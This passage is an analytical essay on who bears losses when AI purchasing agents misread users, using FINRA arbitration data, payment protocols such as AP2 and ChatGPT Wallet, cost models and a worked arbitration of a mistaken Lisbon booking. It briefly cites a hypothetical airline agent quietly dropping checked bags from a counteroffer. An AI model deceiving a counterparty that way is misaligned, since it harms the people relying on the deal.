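Customers alleged unsuitability almost four times as often as unauthorised trading, though these are only allegations, and lawyers often include every claim that might succeed. Confirmations and phone records may help explain the difference, because they make it risky for a broker to trade without permission but do little to prevent a bad recommendation. If AI agents follow the same pattern, signed mandates will settle many disputes over permission but leave disputes over purpose unresolved.

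The low success rate is hard to interpret. About 55% of all cases in the forum, including those within the industry, ended in a settlement, and firms have good reason to settle the claims they expect to lose. The 29% figure also counts cases that arbitrators dismissed before considering the merits. FINRA separately lists 81 customer cases decided on the merits after an in-person or video hearing, and customers won damages in 34 of them (42%). Customers did worst when arbitrators decided from documents alone, winning 16 of 91 cases.

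PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues in a comment letter (2026) that the forum overwhelmingly favours brokerage firms. It puts investors' success rate at final hearings in 2025 below 30%. FINRA's *2025 Dispute Resolution Statistics* gives 33% for regular hearings, and 28% including cases decided from documents or after shortened hearings. But a success rate can't show bias unless we know roughly how many claims deserved to win.

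### Who sits on the panel

Studies of how arbitrators are chosen give better evidence of bias. FINRA generates a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some names and ranks the others. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) examined roughly 9,000 securities arbitrations and found that some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others customers. The industry-friendly arbitrators were about 40% more likely to be selected, even though both sides had the same list.

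A brokerage firm that arbitrates every month gets to know the arbitrators and can strike from the list those who tend to favour customers, while a customer who arbitrates once in their life may not know whom to strike. The operator of an AI agent would have the same advantage over its users if the two sides chose an arbitrator, or a reference model, from a list.

Arbitrators' other work may also affect their awards. Choi, Fisch and Pritchard found in *Attorneys as Arbitrators* (2010) that lawyers who represented brokerage firms in other arbitrations awarded investors less than other arbitrators did. Arbitrators with certain industry ties are classed as non-public, and customers can now choose an all-public panel. From 2021 to September 2026, customers won damages in 252 of the 685 cases that all-public panels decided (37%), and in 61 of the 231 decided by panels with one non-public member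 (26%). This doesn't prove that the non-public member caused the difference, because customers with experienced lawyers may have both stronger cases and a better idea of which panel to choose.

### What the awards leave out

FINRA publishes its awards, but most do not explain the result. An award typically lists the claims, the defences and the amount, and arbitrators have to give reasons only if the parties jointly ask for them. The statistics do not break down success rates by type of claim either. If the teacher wins $15,000, nobody outside the panel can tell whether the arbitrators thought the biotech purchase was unauthorised, the commissions were too high, or both.

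Awards also do not bind later panels. Two customers with the same broker and nearly identical accounts can get different results, and a firm that loses one case learns little about what it should change. The detailed law on turnover comes mostly from courts and disciplinary cases, where the decision-makers do explain their reasoning.

Courts rarely correct an arbitration award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set one aside for reasons such as fraud, evident partiality, or arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake of law or fact. *FINRA Arbitration In 2026 And Beyond* describes a case in which a panel found that the brokerage firm Stifel had "actual knowledge of the wrongfulness of the conduct". A federal court in Florida confirmed the award in 2026 after finding that the panel had not exceeded its authority, and Stifel said it would appeal.

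Securities arbitration isn't especially fast, though speed is the usual argument for accepting these limits. Cases with a regular hearing averaged 16.4 months in 2026, and those decided from documents averaged 5.2 months. In March, FINRA (2026) asked for comments on modernising its arbitration rules, guidance and processes.

### AI agents at brokerage firms

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns firms that AI agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". The report doesn't define those words, but they cover both an agent that exceeds what the user permitted and one that stays within the permission but does something the user didn't intend. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to require human review and how to restrict what agents can do. The report creates no new rules for AI agents, but FINRA's existing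 rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, adds that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A broker who has known a customer for years may realise that "I'm fine with some risk" means very little risk, but an agent that reads only the form would miss this. Ruppert also lists agents that firms were beginning to explore, including some that execute trades.

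FINRA published its next oversight report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) explains in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that 25% of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. In the report, FINRA again warns that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and suggests more specific safeguards, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

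In May 2026, the brokerage firm Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026). An agent can carry out a strategy with a set amount of money in a dedicated account, without a person approving each trade. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information. In September, Robinhood introduced its own agents for millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

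It is unclear how far the suitability rules protect these customers. Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest*, a firm that holds a self-directed account has no duty under the regulation when the customer trades without its recommendation. A customer who connects an outside agent seems to be in much the same position. If the agent turns over the account ten times a year, the broker may be able to say that it only carried out orders. The company that built the agent may not be a FINRA member, in which case FINRA's rules don't require it to arbitrate.

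The customer has a better argument if the broker supplies the agent. FINRA treats a human broker's discretionary trades as implicitly recommended, and it would be odd if a firm could avoid that treatment by giving the discretion to software. Still, FINRA has no fixed definition of a recommendation and decides each case on its facts. A firm that supplies the agent may also count as an investment adviser, with duties under a different statute. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, asked the SEC in June for its views on agentic trading, including brokers' responsibilities.

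### What carries over to other agents

The most useful lesson for other AI agents is to ask about permission and purpose separately. The Lisbon ticket would pass a suitability test if the operator had a reasonable basis for thinking it served the user's trip.

An operator could also copy the account form. Before booking anything, its agent could record what the user is trying to do, such as "give a talk at 10:00 on 14 May". The recorded aim would only need to be clear enough for a person to use later, whereas an AP2 constraint has to be checkable by a program.

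The form would probably work better if it asked about the particular trip rather than for a general profile, since people often don't know their aims in the abstract. A user might tick "cheapest" as a general preference and then be furious when the agent saves them six euros by booking a nine-hour layover. Brokers have a similar problem with customers who call themselves aggressive investors but change their minds when the market falls.

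Judging a series of trades together, as arbitrators do, may be even more valuable for AI agents, which can make many small purchases quickly. Suppose a grocery agent buys 400 euros of food in a month through 20 orders, each with a 4-euro delivery fee. Each order is sensible by itself, but delivery adds 80 euros, or 20% of the cost of the food. Two larger orders would have cost 8 euros to deliver. An AP2 budget would not prevent this if the total stayed under the limit, and a limit on how often the agent may buy would help only if the user had set one. Someone reviewing the whole month would notice the problem immediately, especially if the operator earned part of each delivery fee.

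The exception for time and price suggests a sensible default for small amounts of discretion. A user who has chosen which ticket to buy can let an agent wait for a good price that day, but the permission should not last for weeks unless the user renews it.

The law governing brokers is harder to copy. A broker owes customers some duties that the account agreement can't remove, while the operator of a booking agent may disclaim almost all responsibility except where consumer law prevents it. Brokerage firms also have to supervise their staff, and FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't pay an award. The Lisbon user may have to pursue an operator that has no office in their country and no regulator that deals with late flights.

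The evidence also depends on regulation. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it also required brokers to keep records of certain information they collect from retail customers or give to them. The teacher can expect her account form to exist because the law required the firm to keep it. A travel operator might have deleted the user's original request after a month, unless some other law required the operator to keep it.

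## Matching the standard to the decision-maker

Arbitrators in a case like the teacher's have several months to examine an account form and a phone log, whereas the airline's verifier had about a second and only a destination and a range of dates to work from. They can't reach equally good judgements, so each should go only as far down the list of questions as its information and time allow.

| Decision-maker | What it can see | Time | Effect of a mistake | Standard |
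|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The signed mandates and the order | Seconds | A wrong refusal loses a sale; someone can correct a wrong pass later | Literal reading of each constraint |
| Card dispute process | The order, delivery records, perhaps the mandates | Weeks or months | An innocent merchant may lose the money | What the user approved and what the merchant could see |
| Operator's complaints desk | The request, the logs and any connected accounts | Minutes or days | One refund too many, or a user who takes the claim elsewhere | Purposive reading, with small doubts resolved for the user |
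| Arbitrator | Whatever the parties produce | Months | Courts will rarely correct it | Section 2.02 and the four steps on purpose, with written reasons |
| Court | The same, plus evidence it orders a party to disclose | Often over a year | Later courts may repeat it | The same as the arbitrator's, plus any statute that applies |

The complaints desk is well placed to decide claims, because an employee can open the log, see that the agent never looked at the calendar and refund 389 euros the same day. But the desk decides claims against its own employer, so the user needs to be able to take the claim elsewhere afterwards. The desk should also try to predict what an arbitrator or court would decide. If it applies a stricter standard, users who give up early will get less than users with identical claims who persist.

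A card issuer shouldn't attempt a purposive reading of the mandate, because the merchant usually bears the loss in a card dispute and would be paying for a misunderstanding in a conversation it never saw.

### What mistakes cost

Whether it is worthwhile for a person to check every purchase before it goes through depends on the price of the purchases, even if checking them all would prevent the most harm. The figures here are invented to illustrate this.

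Suppose AI agents make 10,000 purchases of 100 euros each. All of them pass the automatic checks, but 100 defeat the user's purpose and are worth nothing to the user. A company could respond in several ways:

- Rely on the checks alone. The 100 users lose 10,000 euros between them.
- Have a person review every purchase first, at 25 euros each. This costs 250,000 euros and, if the reviewers are perfect, prevents every loss.
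- Have a person decide complaints afterwards, at 40 euros each. If 60 of the 100 users complain and 48 of them win, the decisions cost 2,400 euros and the other 52 users lose 5,200 euros.

The table adds the cost of the reviews or decisions to the losses nobody compensates, and repeats the calculation for purchases of 10,000 euros.

| Approach | Total at 100 euros a purchase | Total at 10,000 euros a purchase |
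|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Review before every purchase | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Decisions on complaints | 7,600 | 522,400 |

Complaints cost the least for the small purchases, and prior review costs the least for the large ones. If the price is *p* euros, the totals are 100*p* for checks alone, 250,000 for prior review and 2,400 + 52*p* for complaints. Complaints therefore cost less than checks alone once the price exceeds 50 euros, and prior review costs less than complaints above about 4,760 euros.

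The threshold rises from 50 euros to about 114 if another 60 users complain without good reason and six of them win. For 100-euro purchases, the desk then spends 4,800 euros on decisions and wrongly pays out 600. This brings the total cost to 10,600 euros, which is slightly worse than having no complaints process.

An economist might also object that a refund only moves a loss from the user to the operator, since the 48 purchases are still useless. On that view, a complaints process is worth its cost only if paying refunds gives the operator a reason to make fewer mistakes. It probably does. In the original example, fixing the fault would save the operator up to 7,200 euros in refunds and decisions, or 72 cents for each purchase its agent makes. Checking a calendar should cost much less than that.

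Operators can also review only some purchases. Suppose a program flags 500 that look risky, such as non-refundable tickets for a dated event, and these include 80 of the 100 bad ones. Reviewing them costs 12,500 euros and leaves 20 losses. This beats the original complaints process once the price exceeds about 316 euros, so it would be worth doing for fares like the one to Lisbon. Asking the user to glance at the finished order could be cheaper still, unless the user gets so many requests that they stop reading them.

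### What a passed check should mean later

A dispute body also has to decide how much weight to give the earlier pass. It could treat the pass as conclusive, as a rebuttable presumption, which stands unless the other side disproves it, or as one piece of evidence among others.

Merchants have a good argument that a pass should be conclusive in their favour. The airline ran the checks the protocol gave it, could not see the calendar, and gave up a seat it might have sold to someone else. If users could undo sales whenever their own agents misread them, merchants would turn agents away or raise prices to cover the risk. American law gives banks similar protection for commercial payment orders that pass an agreed security procedure.

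But treating a pass as conclusive would also protect a merchant that caused the mistake. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent planning a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The airline's agent makes a counteroffer that quietly removes the checked bags, and the family's agent accepts. The order may satisfy every signed limit, but the airline shouldn't be able to rely on that to keep what it gained by the trick.

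A presumption with a few narrow exceptions would work better for merchants. The user could rebut it by proving any of the following:

- someone else had used the signing key;
- the merchant had skipped part of the check;
- the merchant knew of the mistake or should have noticed it, as with forty seats for one traveller;
- the merchant had helped to cause the mistake.

The Lisbon user can't prove any of these. Treating the pass only as evidence would give merchants too little protection, because a shop selling a 30-euro kettle can't be expected to debate what the buyer wanted it for.

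The operator's position is different because its agent drafted the constraints. If passing the check settled disputes between the user and the operator, the operator would do best to list as few constraints as possible. An agent whose form contained just a maximum price could exceed its mandate only by overspending.

An operator could more reasonably ask for a presumption that the agent acted within its authority. The user approved the limits, and the operator needs some way to dismiss complaints from users who only regret the result. But the user normally has to prove that the agent exceeded its authority, so a presumption would add little when the evidence is complete. When the evidence is incomplete, it would mostly help operators that had lost or deleted their logs.

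In a dispute between user and operator, a pass should therefore count only as evidence, and how much it counts should depend on the complaint. A pass almost settles a complaint that the fare was too high, but it is irrelevant to a complaint about the arrival time, because no constraint covered that. It should count for more if the user typed the limits personally.

A failed check needs similar care. The evening flight on 13 May would have failed, although the user's own sentence allowed it.

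### Card disputes

Visa has long sorted disputes into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes, and Mastercard's categories are similar. "Authorisation" here means the bank's approval of the payment, not an agent's authority. Consumer disputes include goods that never arrived, arrived broken or did not match the merchant's description. None of these categories fits a purchase where the merchant delivered the order correctly but the shopper's own agent made a mistake in placing it.

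The Lisbon user could only claim fraud or claim that the flight was not as described. The fraud claim would probably fail once the airline produced the signed mandate, and the other would fail because the airline described the flight accurately. If the two sides' banks can't agree, the card network can decide the dispute, but its fees may exceed the fare.

Wagman similarly concludes that existing dispute procedures may offer some remedy for a purchase that was authorised, delivered and wrong, but don't clearly establish who should bear the loss when the agent's judgement was at fault. According to a legal note published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, dispute procedures assume that a person started the transaction, which is harder to maintain when an agent acts on standing instructions.

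JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with card numbers that customers have given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers think agents' transactions could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

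### ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for American subscribers to its Pro plan, avoids much of the problem for now by asking the user about each order. OpenAI also promises a security check for every purchase and keeps the card's existing protections "for eligible disputes" (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

In *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a Korean guide to the product, Park (2026) explains that the user sees the merchant, items, total, card, delivery details and any recurring charge, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Under the terms, the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen. If anything important changes before payment, the agent has to ask again. Wallet accepts Chase cards once the customer has approved the connection in Chase's app, so the bank seems to object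 more to agents using a bare card number than to agents in general.

In OpenAI's demonstration, a user wants a present for around $100. The agent suggests a herb gift set at $59.97, then asks the user to approve the full amount, $66.30. A similar approval screen would have shown Fowler that his $13.19 eggs were about to cost $31.43.

After the purchase, the merchant handles refunds and cancellations, and the card issuer handles disputes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example of an eligible dispute. A user whose agent misunderstood them therefore has to complain to the merchant or card issuer, which never saw their instructions to the agent, rather than to OpenAI, whose systems received them.

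A user who approved an order for a Lisbon flight that clearly showed a 13:00 arrival would have a weak complaint against anyone. But an order that read "Flight to Lisbon, 14 May, 389 euros" would also identify the item and the amount, and a user could approve it without learning when the flight lands.

Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases over time. Park describes a planned version in which the user sets a spending limit in advance. An earlier OpenAI checkout system already limited the payment itself through OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, under which a payment token works once, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. If Wallet users start approving limits instead of orders, they will be in the same position as the Lisbon user.

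### AP2's table and a proposed dispute protocol

The first version of AP2 contains a table of six kinds of dispute: the two kinds of mistaken purchase, false denials of a purchase by users, non-delivery by merchants, account takeovers by criminals, and orders altered in transit by attackers. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* introduces the table as an outline of how liability could be allocated, but the table lists only the key evidence for each case, not who pays. It also has no row for a purchase that satisfies the signed mandate but defeats its purpose.

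Under the principles above AP2's table, accountability should fall on a user, merchant or issuer in the vast majority of cases, and on an AI agent only if a "load bearing decision" by the agent was wrong. AP2's example is a fraudster who takes over an agent. Choosing a useless flight is arguably a load-bearing decision too, but the operator is not among the parties normally held accountable.

Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol that deals with purpose directly. It is an individual Internet-Draft from September 2026 by Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI, and has no formal standing in the internet standards process. Code would decide whether the agent had stayed within its signed mandate. Arbitrators would decide whether something was "formally compliant but unfit for principal's purpose", which is a fair description of the Lisbon ticket. Their powers and deadlines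 would depend on the tier of the purchase:

| | Middle tier, up to $1,000 | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Who decides | An AI panel | A human panel |
| Time to decide | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

The Lisbon user couldn't use this protocol, because its first version covers only disputes between American businesses. Even if it covered consumers, the user would have to claim against the airline, which did nothing wrong, rather than the operator of their own agent, because the parties are always the two principals.

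The 72-hour limit is also harsh, because silence counts as approval. If the period began when the airline issued the ticket, a user who first read the itinerary a week later would be too late to object. Agency law does not treat silence as ratification so readily.

Stone supports the split between code and arbitrators with what the draft calls empirical data from existing platforms. According to Stone, about 40% of cases at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, concern an unclear specification, and platforms such as Upwork and eBay can settle at most 60–95% of disputes automatically. SwarmSync would choose the protocol's first pool of arbitrators, so Stone has an interest in showing that arbitrators are needed. Stone acknowledges that the system depends on a tool that turns an English request into machine-readable tests, and expects the system to become uneconomic for purchases under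 $10 if the tool is poor. An AP2 agent has to do much the same job when it drafts constraints, and the agent in the Lisbon case did it badly.

### Who should bear the loss

At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The case for this is that the provider has the logs, can fix the fault for everyone and can spread the expense. In the invented example, refunding all 100 bad purchases would add one euro to the price of each 100-euro purchase, which most people would pay to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing all 100 euros.

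The rule would still leave room for dispute. The Lisbon operator would reply that its software followed instructions because the booking met all three constraints. Whether it "exceeded" them depends on how the mandate is read. A promise to refund every disappointing purchase would avoid that argument, but it would encourage careless requests, and operators might refuse the difficult tasks people most want help with.

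Others would leave the loss with the user, who chose to delegate, wrote the request and benefits when things go well. Some banks seem to have written this position into their terms. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts.

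Banks can reasonably argue that they shouldn't bear the loss when the only complaint is that the agent misread a request the bank never saw. That argument is much weaker if the bank's own security failed. The operator can't rely on it, because the user can't inspect the agent's hidden instructions or improve its model. Users may be unable to recover the loss from the bank or the airline, but they should be able to recover it from an operator whose agent exceeded the mandate.

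Wagman suggests settling the allocation in advance, for example by asking who could have prevented the harm with the least effort or expense. In the Lisbon case, that is probably the operator, whose agent only had to open the calendar. The user could have typed "I speak at 10:00" in a few seconds, but had no reason to think it necessary. In other cases, the merchant can prevent the harm most easily. For example, if a request for seats "close to the main stage" could mean three different blocks, AP2's first version lets the ticket seller bring the user back to choose one.

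Wagman cites the card industry's move to chips as a precedent. The networks made whichever party had not adopted the new technology pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud, which gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade. That rule was easy to apply because anyone could find out whether a shop's terminal read chips. It is much harder to determine who could have prevented a loss most cheaply, and sensible people may disagree. A workable rule for AI agents would need to depend on facts that are just as easy to check, such as whether the operator showed the user the finished order.

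The lowest-cost test can also give a different result from asking whether the agent kept to its mandate. Suppose the user had connected no calendar and never mentioned the talk. The booking would probably have been authorised, but the operator could have programmed its agent to ask every conference traveller when they needed to arrive. The test might therefore make the operator pay anyway. That may be good policy, but a dispute body should present it as a rule for allocating losses, not as a finding that the agent disobeyed.

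Wagman doubts that the companies writing payment protocols will settle any of this, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

### A decision on the Lisbon booking

An arbitrator could decide the user's claim against the operator as follows, assuming some facts that were open until now. The talk had been in the calendar for two months, and the log shows that the agent never opened it. The operator's message said only "Lisbon flight booked, 389 euros", and the user replied "great". The user discovered the arrival time late on 13 May, after the evening flight had left, and did not travel. The organisers would have paid for the hotel. The user claims the fare and a 500-euro speaking fee, and the operator's terms do not validly exclude either claim.

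1. **Parties and ratification.** This claim is between user and operator, so the test is actual authority. The airline is not a party and keeps the fare. The user's "great" did not ratify the booking, because the user did not know when the flight landed.

2. **The signed mandate.** The booking met the limits on destination, date and price. The pass is good evidence on those points. It proves nothing about the arrival time.

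3. **What the agent was told and knew.** The user asked to get to "the Lisbon conference, 14–16 May". The user had also connected a calendar with the talk in it. A booking agent that knows its user is going to a conference should check the calendar for those dates, so the agent had notice of the talk.

4. **The words.** "14–16 May" could mean conference dates or travel dates. Even if the agent reasonably chose travel dates, that did not make a 13:00 arrival acceptable. If it could find no suitable flight on the 14th, it should have asked about the 13th, and nothing suggests that it lacked the time.

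5. **The purpose.** The user wanted to attend the conference and give the talk. A flight that landed three hours after the talk began defeated the second aim. The user never approved an order that showed the arrival time.

6. **Whose reading.** The standard is a competent assistant with the same access. Three travel agents received the file as it stood at the time of booking, without the outcome. All of them opened the calendar and chose the 396-euro flight on 13 May. The arbitrator did not need a reference model.

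7. **The drafter.** The evidence gives an answer, so no tie-breaker is necessary. If one were, the operator's software wrote "travel date", and the doubt that label created would count against the operator.

8. **The limits of this decision.** The arbitrator had the request, the log, the calendar and the experts' report, which is enough to answer each question. The bank had none of these when it refused a refund, so its refusal carries no weight here.

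The booking was outside the mandate, so the operator must return the 389-euro fare. The operator also owes 104 euros for the lost talk, which is the 500-euro fee minus the 396 euros the user would have spent on the right flight. The total award is 493 euros.
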